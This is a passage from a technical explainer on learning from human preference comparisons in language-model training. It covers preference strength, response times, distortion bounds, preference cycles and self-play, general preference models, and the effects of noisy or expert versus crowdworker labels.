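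A model trained on these amounts predicted held-out amounts with 56% less squared error than one trained only on winners. That is encouraging, but the test favoured the first model because it had been trained in the units of the test. Whitfill and Slocum also argue against the Bradley–Terry model on the grounds that the amounts don't follow a logistic distribution. This argument seems weaker, because Bradley–Terry specifies the noise for a given pair, not how value differences are spread across pairs.

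Another approach avoids numbers altogether. Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences*, propose showing an annotator two comparisons and asking which preference is stronger. If she says that the preference for A over B is stronger than the preference for C over D, then

$$r(A) - r(B) > r(C) - r(D).$$

The two comparisons can come from different prompts, so an annotator could say that the medical correction matters more than the spelling correction. The wording of the question is important, though, because she might reasonably choose the spelling correction if asked which comparison is clearer.

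Kaufmann and colleagues note that, under reasonable assumptions, enough answers of this kind determine one person's values except for the choice of zero point and unit. The answers don't provide a common unit for different people.

Chittepu and colleagues tested the method on UltraFeedback, a dataset in which language models had scored the responses. They paired 5,000 preferences at random and asked GPT-4.1 which preference in each pair was stronger. It judged 7.9% of the pairs to be ties, and its judgments on the rest matched the order implied by the scores 75.4% of the time. They then trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with a version of DPO in which the weaker preference sets a target margin for the stronger one. A separate reward model scored its responses higher than those of ordinary DPO 62.2% of the time, compared with 56.9% for the best alternative, which used the scores directly.

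In a related test with labels derived from the scores, replacing the labels with random ones lowered the win rates, so the original labels helped. But all the strength labels came from language models, so the results don't show how consistently people would rate the strength of a preference.

### Response times

People tend to decide faster when the options differ more in value. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues use this to infer preferences without assuming any particular shape for the noise. They assume only that a larger perceived difference leads to a faster choice. Their test counts how many choices each option has received within one second, two seconds, and so on. If A never has fewer choices than B, A's average value must be at least as high as B's.

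The person who perceives A as 1 unit better on 70% of occasions and 3 units worse on the rest would choose B quickly and A slowly. B would therefore outnumber A among her fastest choices, and the test would correctly not support the conclusion that she prefers A.

A more specific theory, the drift-diffusion model, describes a decision as evidence accumulating gradually. The evidence starts at zero and fluctuates randomly, but drifts towards the better option at a speed $v$ equal to the difference in value. The person chooses when the evidence reaches a boundary at $b$ or $-b$. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) notes that a standard version of this model reduces exactly to Bradley–Terry if one ignores response times. In the notation here, the reward gap is $2bv$.

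The response times show that the majority's preferences are mild. With $b = 1$, the two-thirds who prefer A have a drift of 1 and take 0.76 units of time on average, while the third who prefer B have a drift of −3 and take 0.33. Echenique and colleagues weight each choice by a function of its response time, with very fast choices counting most. They prove that the weighted average converges to the true average drift, even if each person is anonymous and makes only one choice. The value of $b$ can be inferred from the fastest responses, but it must be the same for everyone.

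They tested the method on 13,793 choices by 98 people between a smaller reward that day and a larger one later. The target was the average of the participants' individual weights on money and delay. With 5,000 anonymous choices, the direction of the estimate had a cosine similarity of about 0.998 to the target, against 0.993 to 0.994 for a Bradley–Terry model without response times. These correspond to errors of about 4 and 6.5 degrees. The improvement is small and the Bradley–Terry model was already close, which supports using that model within a single task. *A General Framework for Estimating Preferences Using Response Time Data* (2025) had earlier found that response times improved predictions in the same experiment.

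Response times for language-model outputs are much messier because they also depend on the length of the responses, the annotator's speed, and how much evidence the annotator waits for before choosing. Kaufmann and colleagues therefore compared times only within each annotator and among responses of similar length. In simulations, their method matched a Bradley–Terry model while using 61% to 83% as much data. On MultiPref, however, response times didn't help, possibly because the recorded times included rating and justifying the choices. Even the annotators' own statements of whether a preference was slight or clear improved the RewardBench 2 score by only 0.6 points, which was not statistically significant.

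### How much average welfare can be lost

If comparisons don't reveal how strong preferences are, a policy trained on them may give people less value on average than another policy would. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculate how large this loss can be. They assume that each person gives every response a utility between 0 and 1, and prefers $y$ to $y'$ with probability $\sigma(\beta(u(y) - u(y')))$. The constant $\beta$, which is the same for everyone, measures how reliably people choose the response they value more. It is unrelated to the $\beta$ in DPO.

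The distortion of a training method is the highest average utility that any allowed policy could achieve, divided by the average utility of the policy that the method produces. Gölz and colleagues take the worst case over all populations, with unlimited data. If each person supplies one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

$$\frac{\beta}{2}\cdot\frac{1 + e^{-\beta}}{1 - e^{-\beta}} = \frac{\beta/2}{\tanh(\beta/2)}$$

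when there are many possible responses. This is 1.08 for $\beta = 1$, about 2.5 for $\beta = 5$, and 5 for $\beta = 10$.

The proof uses a small group with strong preferences. Let $\beta = 10$, and suppose 4.8% of people assign a utility of 1 to response $a$ and 0 to every other response. The other 95.2% assign 0 to $a$ and 0.01 to every other response. The population then splits evenly on every pair of responses, so all the preference gaps are zero and no method can identify $a$. Yet the average utility of $a$ is 0.048, five times that of any other response.

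One method achieves the best possible guarantee. Nash learning from human feedback looks for a policy whose average preference gap against every other allowed policy is at least zero. Gölz and colleagues show that the preference gap always satisfies

$$D(y, y') \leq \frac{\beta}{2}\,\bar{u}(y) - \tanh\!\left(\frac{\beta}{2}\right)\bar{u}(y'),$$

where $\bar{u}$ is the average utility across people. The same inequality holds for policies. If $y$ stands for the Nash policy and $y'$ for the policy with the highest average utility, the left side is at least zero, and rearranging gives exactly the bound above.

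Standard RLHF has weaker guarantees. Without a limit on how far the policy can move from the reference policy, its worst-case distortion is at least about $\beta$ when $\beta$ is large, and at most the square of the optimal bound, which is 25 for $\beta = 10$. With such a limit, the distortion can grow exponentially in $\beta$. This happens when most comparisons involve a popular response that the reference policy almost never produces. The reward model fits those comparisons well but may badly rank the remaining responses, which are the ones the policy has to choose from. DPO has the same distortion as RLHF in this analysis.

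These are worst cases, and they depend heavily on where utility has its zero. If the 95.2% had given $a$ a utility of 0.5 and the other alternatives 0.51, they would have made the same choices, but $a$ would have been only 1.08 times as good as the others on average. No comparison can determine which case is true. Using a common $\beta$ also assumes equal noise again. Within this framework, response times would remove the problem. Echenique and colleagues show that their method's distortion falls to 1 with enough data, provided that the drift-diffusion model holds with a common boundary.

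Losses may be much smaller in practice. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) used people's ratings of four coffees to simulate one comparison per person, and measured average utility with held-out ratings. Under Nash learning, the worst-off group had an average distortion of 1.28. The paper's method, which can give different groups different coffees, reduced this to 1.08. The method matches the optimal bound for every group at once, even when the groups overlap, and does better still when the members of a group share a favourite. Because the comparisons were simulated, the experiment doesn't test whether real coffee drinkers choose with the kind of noise the theory assumes.

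## Scoring many responses when preferences may run in cycles

A preference gap compares two responses, but a language model has to choose among many. In the earlier example, 51% of annotators prefer $a$ to $b$, 60% prefer $a$ to $c$, and 99% prefer $b$ to $c$. The table gives the gap of each row's response over each column's response, and the last column gives the row's average gap over the other two responses.

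| | over $a$ | over $b$ | over $c$ | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a$ | 0 | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.11 |
| $b$ | −0.02 | 0 | 0.98 | 0.48 |
| $c$ | −0.20 | −0.98 | 0 | −0.59 |

The average gap is the response's Borda score, named after Jean-Charles de Borda, who proposed an equivalent way of counting votes in the eighteenth century. By this measure, $b$ is the best response because it beats $c$ by a large margin.

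Fitting one reward per response gives the same order. Training raises a response's reward if the response wins more often in the data than the model predicts, and lowers it if the response wins less often. When annotators compare all pairs equally often, the rewards settle where

$$\sum_{y' \neq y} p(y \succ y') = \sum_{y' \neq y} \sigma\big(r(y) - r(y')\big)$$

for every response $y$. Here the rewards are 0.17 for $a$, 0.75 for $b$ and −0.92 for $c$, if they average zero. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, prove a version of this equation that includes a penalty on large rewards. The right-hand side is larger for responses with higher rewards, so the rewards must come out in the same order as the Borda scores, as Siththaranjan and colleagues had already observed.

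The gaps can also serve as payoffs in a game. Two players each name a response without seeing the other's choice. The first player receives the gap of her response over her opponent's, and the opponent loses the same amount, so the game is zero-sum. A player who always names $a$ never has a negative expected payoff, whereas a player who names $b$ loses 0.02 on average against $a$. The game therefore selects $a$, which is called a Condorcet winner because it beats every other response with probability above one half.

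Whether $a$ or $b$ is the better choice depends on what $c$ is. If $c$ is gibberish that no developer would deploy, it is odd to choose between $a$ and $b$ based on how they compare with $c$. If $c$ is a typical answer from a rival model, beating it 99% of the time may be worth much more than a two-point lead over $b$.

This table has no cycle, but it breaks a condition that the Bradley–Terry model imposes. Weak stochastic transitivity requires that if $a$ beats $b$ and $b$ beats $c$, each with probability at least one half, then $a$ beats $c$ with probability at least one half. A cycle violates this condition. Under the same premise, strong stochastic transitivity requires $p(a \succ c)$ to be at least as large as both $p(a \succ b)$ and $p(b \succ c)$. The Bradley–Terry model always satisfies the strong condition, because the reward gap between $a$ and $c$ is the sum of the gaps between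 $a$ and $b$ and between $b$ and $c$. The table satisfies only the weak condition, since 0.60 is less than 0.99.

### A population with no best response

The earlier example from Munos and colleagues, with three types of people in equal numbers, produces a cycle. One type always prefers $y_2$ to $y_1$, another always prefers $y_1$ to $y_3$, and another always prefers $y_3$ to $y_2$. On every other pair, people choose each response half the time. As calculated earlier, $y_2$ then beats $y_1$ with probability 2/3, and the same goes for $y_1$ against $y_3$ and for $y_3$ against $y_2$. The gaps are:

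| | over $y_1$ | over $y_2$ | over $y_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $y_1$ | 0 | −1/3 | 1/3 |
| $y_2$ | 1/3 | 0 | −1/3 |
| $y_3$ | −1/3 | 1/3 | 0 |

Every row adds up to zero, so the Borda scores are tied. No reward function can reproduce the table, because that would require $r(y_2) > r(y_1) > r(y_3) > r(y_2)$. The log-odds of each win are $\log 2 \approx 0.69$, so they add up to 2.08 around the cycle, whereas reward gaps around any cycle add up to zero. The best-fitting reward model gives all three responses the same score and predicts a win probability of 1/2 for every pair.

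In the game, a player who always names the same response loses 1/3 on average to an opponent who names the one that beats it. Suppose instead that she names the responses with probabilities $q_1$, $q_2$ and $q_3$. Her expected payoffs against $y_1$, $y_2$ and $y_3$ are

$$\frac{q_2 - q_3}{3}, \qquad \frac{q_3 - q_1}{3}, \qquad \frac{q_1 - q_2}{3}.$$

These add up to zero, so if one is positive, another must be negative. She can avoid a losing matchup only if all three are zero, which means naming each response a third of the time. When both players do this, neither can gain by changing strategy, so it is a Nash equilibrium.

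The equilibrium moves only slightly if the population changes slightly. If the type that prefers $y_2$ to $y_1$ falls to 30% of people and the other two types rise to 35% each, the equilibrium becomes 35% $y_1$, 35% $y_2$ and 30% $y_3$. The fitted reward is then slightly higher for $y_1$ than for $y_2$ or $y_3$, and Munos and colleagues note that a policy that simply maximises reward would always answer $y_1$. If the type that prefers $y_2$ to $y_1$ instead became slightly more common than the other two, that policy would always answer $y_2$.

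Ordinary training includes a KL penalty, which would make this contrast less stark. In the example with 30%, the fitted rewards are only about 0.03, −0.03 and 0. With $\tau = 0.1$ and an evenly split reference policy, the trained policy would give the responses probabilities of about 45%, 23% and 32%.

Cycles can arise even when every person has a consistent ranking. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) illustrates this with three people. If Ana ranks the responses A, B, C, Bob ranks them B, C, A, and Carla ranks them C, A, B, then two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. A model that always answers A gives Ana her favourite and Bob his least favourite every time. A model that picks among the three at random gives each person their favourite a third of the time. The average rank across the three people is the same for both models, but with the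 random model each person does equally well.

Nash learning from human feedback, described earlier, looks for an equilibrium policy, whose average gap over every other policy is at least zero. This policy is also called a minimax winner, a von Neumann winner or a maximal lottery. Wang, Liu and Jin (2023), in *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?*, note that one always exists and that it extends the Condorcet winner. It exists because, by John von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928, the highest average gap one player can guarantee herself equals the lowest her opponent can hold her to. Both players face the same table, so that gap is zero.

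Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) prove in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* that, if no pair is exactly tied, the equilibrium is a single response when there is a Condorcet winner and a mix of at least three otherwise. They also prove that some reward can order every pair as the majority does if and only if there are no cycles. That reward may not match the preference probabilities, and training may find a different one, as in the first table above.

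### Training one policy against itself

One way to find an equilibrium is to train two policies against each other, but this takes memory for both and is often unstable. Swamy and colleagues prove that one policy is enough, because the gap changes sign when the two policies swap places. The first policy is trained to raise $D(\pi, \pi')$, and the second is trained to lower it, which is the same as raising $-D(\pi, \pi') = D(\pi', \pi)$. Each policy is therefore trained to increase its own gap over the other. If they start out identical and follow the same update rule, they stay identical, so only one needs to be stored.

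In practice, the policy generates several responses to a prompt and a preference model compares every pair. Each response's share of wins becomes its reward for the next update. This share amounts to a Borda score against the policy's own responses, so it changes as the policy does.

Suppose the policy in the three-type example gives $y_1$ half the time and each other response a quarter of the time. The average gaps against this policy are 0 for $y_1$, 0.083 for $y_2$ and −0.083 for $y_3$, so the next update favours $y_2$. Once $y_2$ becomes common, $y_3$ starts to win, and the policy may keep moving around the cycle.

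The guarantee from Swamy and colleagues therefore applies to the average of all the policies so far. It relies on "no-regret" learning algorithms, which ensure that, over many rounds, no fixed policy would have done noticeably better than the learner against the same opponents. The learner's opponent in each round was its own current policy, and a policy's gap over itself is zero, so the learner's average payoff was zero. No fixed policy can then have more than a small gap over the average policy, and that gap shrinks towards zero as training continues.

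Storing or averaging many versions of a large language model would be impractical. Munos and colleagues avoid this by training the policy against a blend of itself and the initial policy. They prove that, in a simplified setting, the latest policy converges to the equilibrium of a game with a KL penalty.

Swamy and colleagues tested self-play on simulated control tasks. When they created cycles by combining groups with different preferences, self-play consistently found a minimax winner, while the method with a reward model always settled on a single behaviour. Wu, Sun and colleagues (2024) applied a related method to Mistral-7B-Instruct in *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment*, using a small preference model with 0.4 billion parameters to compare responses. After an adjustment for length, the trained model won 28.5% of comparisons with GPT-4-Turbo on the AlpacaEval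 2.0 benchmark, more than 11 percentage points above its starting level.

Hu, Bai and colleagues (2026) have since used self-play to train image generators in *Towards General Preference Alignment*, and report that it outperforms existing preference-training methods. Neither the language nor the image experiments were designed around cyclic preferences, so the gains may have other causes, such as the fresh responses the policy generates in each round.

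### Models that take both responses as input

Self-play needs a preference model that can represent cycles. The most direct kind takes the prompt and both responses as input and returns $p(y \succ y' \mid x)$. For example, Munos and colleagues ask a language model which of two summaries is better and train it to predict the recorded winner. Such a model can learn a separate probability for each pair, so it can represent the table of 2/3s.

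However, the number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of responses. Sixteen responses need only 16 rewards but form 120 pairs. The predicted preference may also depend on which response comes first in the input, and running each pair in both orders to correct for this doubles the comparisons to 240.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, propose a general preference model that processes each response once but can still represent cycles. It gives each response a vector, a list of numbers, instead of a single reward. In the smallest version, $y$ and $y'$ have two-number vectors $v$ and $v'$, and the preference probability is

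$$p(y \succ y') = \sigma\big(\lambda\, (Rv)^{\top} v'\big), \qquad R = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & -1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The positive number $\lambda$ depends only on the prompt. Multiplying out gives $(Rv)^{\top} v' = v_1 v'_2 - v_2 v'_1$, which changes sign when the responses swap places because $R$ is skew-symmetric. This means that swapping its rows and columns reverses the sign of every entry. The two probabilities for a pair therefore add up to 1. Larger versions use more pairs of numbers and add up the results.

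If the vectors have length 1, they are points on a circle, and the log-odds of $y$ beating $y'$ are $\lambda$ times the sine of the anticlockwise angle from $y$ to $y'$. To represent the three-type population, we can put $y_2$ at 0°, $y_1$ at 120° and $y_3$ at 240°. Each response then beats the one 120° anticlockwise from it. The sine of 120° is 0.866, so with $\lambda = 0.8$ the log-odds of each win are 0.69 and the probability is 2/3, as required.

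The Bradley–Terry model is a special case. If $v = (r, 1)$, $v' = (r', 1)$ and $\lambda = 1$, the formula gives log-odds of $r - r'$.

Zhang and colleagues tested the general preference model on artificial cycles built from UltraFeedback. In one dataset, for example, honesty beat truthfulness, truthfulness beat helpfulness, and helpfulness beat honesty. The model predicted 100% of comparisons correctly in all four datasets, while a Bradley–Terry model predicted 50% to 63% correctly. No reward model could have exceeded 67%, because any ranking of three responses gets at least one of the three comparisons in a cycle wrong.

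On RewardBench, which uses ordinary preference pairs, the best general preference model scored 82.3% and the Bradley–Terry model 74.9% when both used Gemma-2B. With the larger Llama-3.1-8B, the scores were 91.9% and 90.6%. The general preference model's higher scores probably don't come from its ability to model cycles, because the benchmark's pairs are separate and a reward could in principle order every one correctly.

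Language models trained for three rounds with the general preference model had higher raw win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0 than those trained with the Bradley–Terry model in all four comparisons. After adjustment for length, their win rates were lower in all four. In one comparison, their responses averaged 3,249 tokens (pieces of text), compared with 1,969 for the Bradley–Terry version.

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, found that the general preference model with two numbers per response can't represent a cycle together with a response that beats every member of it. A response beats exactly those that lie within half a turn anticlockwise of it, but the members of a cycle are spread around the whole circle, so no half-turn contains them all. Longer vectors help, but Huang and colleagues prove that for any fixed length, some cycles still can't be represented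 together with such a response.

Their solution is to add an ordinary reward gap to the log-odds from the vectors, so that a response with a high enough reward beats everything in the cycle. In 2026 they reported average scores on RewardBench 2, where the model has to pick the best of several responses. With Gemma-2B, the combined model scored 57.6%, the best general preference model 56.4%, and Bradley–Terry 55.9%. With Llama-3.1-8B, the combined model scored 70.95%, Bradley–Terry 70.10%, and the best general preference model 70.08%. So for the larger model, replacing the reward with vectors didn't help, and combining them added less than one point.

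### When near-copies change the ranking

A response's Borda score depends on which responses it is compared with, so adding a response can change the order of the others. Suppose one description of Paris focuses on romance, another on art and a third on food. If 60% of people prefer romance to art, 65% prefer romance to food, and 80% prefer art to food, the Borda scores are 0.25 for romance and 0.20 for art. If we add a second description of the food that is nearly identical to the first, art's large margin over food counts twice. Art then moves into first place with a score of 0.33, compared with 0.27 for romance, even though nobody's preferences have changed.

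A fitted reward changes in the same way if annotators compare all pairs equally often. The problem arises because these percentages don't fit the Bradley–Terry model. If they did, one set of rewards would match every pair exactly, and a copy would receive the same reward as the original without affecting the others. Copies don't distort the game's result in either case. Romance beats every other description, so it wins before and after the addition. If someone copied $y_1$ in the three-type example, the two versions would share its one-third of the probability.

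Procaccia and colleagues demonstrated the effect with real text. They had GPT-4o-mini write descriptions of Paris and play three types of annotator, who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. A reward model trained on the original comparisons gave romance the highest average reward. When they added near-copies to the dataset, the highest reward went to art.

They also propose a remedy: weighting each response based on how much of the space of possible responses lies closer to it than to any other in the dataset. Two near-copies then share roughly the weight that one of them would have had alone. With these weights, the rewards for the three topics stayed about the same when the copies were added. The method assumes that people feel similarly about texts that are close together, which may not hold for factual questions. Two answers that differ only in the name of the South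 African president are close in wording, but nearly everyone would prefer the correct one.

Procaccia and colleagues say that their case study doesn't show how common near-copies are in practice. But near-copies are an extreme example of uneven sampling, and Munos and colleagues make the more general point that a fitted reward depends on the policy that generated the responses. In theory, a pair-input model avoids this because it learns each pair's probability separately. With limited data, though, it will also be more accurate on the kinds of pairs it was trained on most.

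Rankings of whole language models have the same problem. AlpacaEval ranks models by their win rates against a single baseline, GPT-4-Turbo. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025) compared 20 models with one another and found that the ranking changed with the choice of baseline. Fitting a Bradley–Terry model to all the comparisons instead raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, which uses human judgments, from 95.0% to 96.4%. So a single score per model can work well if it is based on a wide range of opponents.

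### How common cycles are

Nobody seems to know how often people's preferences among language-model responses form cycles. Papers that propose methods for cyclic preferences tend to cite Amos Tversky's 1969 experiments on individual decision-making, and Munos and colleagues call the existence of such preferences in individuals a long-standing research question. Preference datasets rarely help, because a typical response appears in only one comparison.

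Liu, Long and colleagues use a theoretical model to argue that cycles are almost inevitable. In the model, at least three annotators each rank the responses at random, though some rankings can be more likely than others. As the number of responses grows, the probability of at least one cycle approaches 1 exponentially fast. Cycles are much rarer with few responses. If three people rank three responses at random, with every ranking equally likely, 12 of the 216 possible combinations of rankings produce a cycle, or about 6%. Real preferences are also less random than this when some answers are clearly better. A cycle among bad answers matters little in practice if everyone prefers the same good answer.

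Small samples can create cycles that don't exist in the population. Suppose $a$ beats $b$ and $b$ beats $c$ with probability 0.6 each, and $a$ beats $c$ with probability 0.69, as the Bradley–Terry model predicts. If one annotator judges each pair, the three labels will form a cycle 22% of the time. If all three probabilities are 0.5, they will form a cycle 25% of the time.

Xu and colleagues used two older OpenAI models as judges to compare answers from sets of three language models, in both orders. GPT-4-Turbo's preferences formed cycles on 4% to 8% of instructions, depending on which models it compared, and most often when all three were about equally good. The rate for GPT-3.5-Turbo was 21% to 23%, close to the 25% expected from coin tosses. Xu and colleagues suspect that GPT-3.5-Turbo couldn't tell which answers were better and mostly followed biases such as a preference for one position.

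These cycles largely disappeared when Xu and colleagues averaged over instructions. When GPT-4-Turbo judged each pair in both orders, its average preferences among the 20 models contained no cycles. A few appeared when it saw each pair in only one randomly chosen order.

Newer judges also produce cycles at different rates. In *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), which covers long answers to questions, the rates were 4.7% for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama-4 and 15.3% for Gemini-2.5. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) found that, among 20 models choosing between options based on Quora questions, more capable models had fewer cycles (correlation −0.67). Position bias accounted for part of this correlation. Without the six most biased models, it was −0.60, and the rank correlation was no longer statistically significant.

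A judge's answers can form a cycle even when its reasoning is coherent. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) proposes that a model may have several competing orderings, each consistent in itself, and use different ones on different occasions. Pooling its answers can then produce a cycle, just as pooling the votes of Ana, Bob and Carla does.

### Whether one reward is enough

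A single reward takes little compute to produce and is easy to use. A developer can score each response once, keep the best, and use the same scores in reinforcement learning. The general preference model takes about as little compute to run, but it doesn't rank responses by itself, so the developer still has to average its predictions or solve a game.

If the Bradley–Terry model is correct, the extra flexibility also brings little benefit in theory. Zhang and Ranganath (2025) prove in *Preference learning made easy* that, under this model, a policy that maximises reward without a KL penalty also has the highest possible win rate against every opponent. Their experiments suggest that how well the optimisation works predicts performance better than the choice among these objectives. These results and the small differences on RewardBench 2 are good reasons to start with an ordinary reward model.

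The proof assumes that the policy can choose any response. Munos and colleagues point out that when the available policies are limited, maximising reward can conflict with winning comparisons, even if the Bradley–Terry model is exactly right. Suppose one policy always gives a response with a reward of 0, and another gives a response with a reward of 3 in 60% of cases and −10 in the rest. The second policy wins 57% of comparisons, but its average reward is −2.2.

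If there is a cycle, how much ignoring it matters depends on the size of the gaps. In the three-type example, a model that always gives the same answer loses to one alternative two-thirds of the time, whereas the equal mixture doesn't lose to any alternative more than half the time. If each response in the cycle beat the next only 55% of the time, the fixed answer would lose to any alternative at most 55% of the time. A developer might reasonably accept that loss rate to avoid giving different users different answers to the same question.

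## Estimating the probability from human annotators

The simplest way to estimate a preference probability is to ask several annotators and count. If $m$ annotators label a pair independently and $k$ of them choose $y$, the estimate is $\hat p = k/m$. Each label counts as 1 with probability $p$ and as 0 otherwise, so it has variance $p(1-p)$, and the average of $m$ labels has variance

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat p) = \frac{p(1-p)}{m}.$$

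The estimate is right on average for any $m$, as Li and colleagues note, but it can be far off when $m$ is small.

Without ties, the estimated gap is $\hat D = 2\hat p - 1$. Doubling a quantity quadruples its variance, and $4p(1-p)$ equals $1 - D^2$, so

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat D) = \frac{4p(1-p)}{m} = \frac{1 - D^2}{m}.$$

If a share $t$ of verdicts are ties, the numerator becomes $1 - t - D^2$.

With four labels, the estimate of a gap near zero has a standard error of $1/\sqrt{4} = 0.5$, on a scale from −1 to 1. If 60% of the population prefers A, four labels produce a majority for A 48% of the time, a majority for B 18% of the time, and an even split otherwise. To estimate a gap near zero to within ±0.1 with 95% confidence, a developer needs about 384 labels per pair, found by solving $1.96/\sqrt{m} = 0.1$ for the number of labels $m$. For a gap of 0.8, about 138 labels give the same precision.

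The standard error formula requires the true gap, and substituting the estimated gap is misleading when the labels are unanimous. Four labels for A give an estimated gap of 1 and an estimated standard error of zero, but a response that only 40% of people prefer would still win all four labels 2.6% of the time.

The labels also have to come from different people. In the divided 60–40 population described earlier, asking ten people ten times each gives a standard error of 0.31 for the gap, compared with 0.10 for asking a hundred people once each.

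Averages over many pairs are much easier to estimate. With one label on each of 10,000 pairs, the estimated average gap has a standard error of at most 0.01, even though each label provides almost no information about its own pair.

### Borrowing information across pairs

Reward models rely on this kind of averaging. A very simple reward model might give every correct answer a reward of $w$ and every incorrect answer a reward of 0. If it is trained on pairs with one of each, the best fit makes $\sigma(w)$ equal to the share of comparisons that the correct answer won. Each pair has only one label, but 10,000 pairs are enough to estimate the probability that the correct answer wins to within about one percentage point.

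With more features the principle is the same. Let $\phi(y)$ be the list of a response's features, $r(y)$ a weighted sum of them, and $z_i$ equal to 1 if $y_i$ won comparison $i$ and 0 if $y_i'$ did. At the best fit,

$$\sum_i \Big(z_i - \sigma\big(r(y_i) - r(y_i')\big)\Big)\big(\phi(y_i) - \phi(y_i')\big) = 0.$$

The prediction errors cancel out across all the pairs that differ in a given feature. A neural network learns its own features, but it shares them between pairs in a similar way.

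Estimating the probability with a model introduces bias. If correct answers win 99% of comparisons about presidents and 70% of those about obscure points of tax law, a model that can't distinguish the two topics predicts something in between for both.

For a fixed number of labels, it usually makes sense to spread them over many pairs. A second label on an old pair and a first label on a new one are about equally informative about features the model has already seen, but the new pair may also have unfamiliar ones. Li and colleagues tried both approaches with 50,000 labels. A judge built on Gemma-2-9B had a mean squared error of 0.076 in its predicted probabilities after training on 50,000 pairs with one label each, and 0.097 after training on 5,000 pairs with ten each. The number of pairs may not explain the whole difference, because the first judge was trained by reinforcement learning and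 the second by imitating target answers. Another model, Qwen-2.5-7B, did slightly worse after training on single labels with a different reward formula than after training on ten labels per pair.

### When labels are wrong

Annotators misread responses and click the wrong button. Suppose each label has a probability $e$ of coming out reversed, whichever response the annotator preferred. The dataset then shows $y$ as the winner with probability

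$$\tilde p = (1 - e)\,p + e\,(1 - p).$$

Subtracting the same expression for $y'$ gives the recorded gap:

$$\tilde D = (1 - 2e)\,D.$$

If 20% of labels are wrong ($e = 0.2$), a preference gap of 0.5 shrinks to 0.3. The more popular response stays ahead as long as $e$ is below one half. But if 10% of labels are wrong, the observed log-odds cannot exceed 2.20 for any pair, and a true preference probability of 0.99 gives observed log-odds of 2.11 instead of 4.60.

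Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, model carelessness instead of misclicks. Their annotator judges a share $\eta$ of the pairs carefully and tosses a coin for the rest, which multiplies the gap by $\eta$. Tossing a coin on 20% of pairs shrinks the gap as much as randomly reversing 10% of labels.

A developer who knows $e$ can divide the recorded gap by $1 - 2e$. This also magnifies the sampling error, so with $e = 0.2$ the 384 labels become about 1,070. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, find the same factor of $1/(1-2e)$ in their bound on the error of a corrected version of DPO. If $L(w, l)$ is the usual loss for the recorded winner and loser, and $L(l, w)$ the loss with the two swapped, they train on

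$$\frac{(1-e)\,L(w,l) - e\,L(l,w)}{1-2e}.$$

Averaged over the random reversals, this loss equals the loss on the correct labels. Label smoothing, a more common remedy, replaces each recorded winner with a soft label of $1-e$. The reversed labels have already shrunk the gap, and smoothing shrinks it again. In the example, it lowers the model's best prediction of the gap from 0.3 to 0.18, further from the true 0.5. In experiments on film reviews and Anthropic's dialogues, Chowdhury and colleagues found that their loss was more robust to reversed labels than either smoothing or plain DPO.

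The error rate $e$ can't be estimated from the counts alone. A recorded gap of 0.3 could be a true gap of 0.3 with no errors or a true gap of 0.5 with 20% errors. The error rate may also vary from pair to pair, as *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) assumes. If annotators make mistakes on 5% of short answers and 30% of long programs, a true gap of 0.6 becomes a recorded gap of 0.54 for the short answers and 0.24 for the programs. Preferences about code then look weak only because code is hard to read.

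Errors in one direction are even worse because they can reverse the sign of the estimated preference gap. For example, if 45% of people prefer A and a fifth of the others choose it only because it is longer, A receives 56% of the labels.

One label per pair is rarely enough to tell which labels are wrong. Luo and colleagues consider a developer who knows the true preference probabilities and thinks each label is equally likely to be right or reversed. The developer's best possible guess about whether a label is reversed is still wrong with probability $(1 - |D|)/2$, where $D$ is the preference gap. For a gap of 0.6, that is 20%. Finding every reversed label in a large dataset requires reward gaps on the order of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. For 10,000 comparisons, that logarithm is 9.2, and a reward gap of that size corresponds to a preference probability of 0.9999.

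Their own method is less ambitious and only gives each comparison a weight, where 1 means trusting the label, ½ ignoring it and 0 reversing it. The weight stays at 1 unless the model being trained clearly contradicts the label. When they reversed 10% to 30% of the labels in a fine-tuning experiment, the trained model's win rate didn't fall as the share grew. It even exceeded the win rate of a model trained with DPO on the original labels, so the method must do more than undo the artificial reversals. It may also be overriding some ordinary disagreement, because it can't distinguish a vote from a 20% minority from a misclick.

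### Experts and crowdworkers on the same pairs

*Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) examines how changing the annotator pool affects preference labels. It uses MultiPref, which has 10,461 comparisons between responses from six models. Two crowdworkers and two screened experts labelled each comparison, and the two experts gave different verdicts on 50.1% of them. To avoid needing a rule for breaking such splits, Jha focused on the 2,885 comparisons where the crowdworkers agreed with each other and the experts agreed with each other. The crowdworkers' verdict still differed from the experts' on 23.6% of these, counting ties as a verdict, and the two groups chose opposite winners on 9.2%.

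Yet the six models rank in the same order whether experts or crowdworkers supply the labels. Jha found the same pattern on MT-Bench, a benchmark for chat models. Its creators and recruited experts named opposite winners on 8.5% of 246 comparable items but ranked six models identically.

Both results can hold because a ranking depends on averages. If changing the annotator pool flips 4.8% of a model's roughly 3,500 comparisons in its favour and 4.4% against it, 9.2% of the winners change but the model's win rate moves by only 0.4 percentage points. Switching from experts to crowdworkers changed the models' win rates by −2.1 to +2.8 points. Two models swap places only if their shifts differ by more than the distance between their win rates, and the distances between neighbours in the ranking were 11.1, 2.9, 2.8, 0.8 and 2.5 points.

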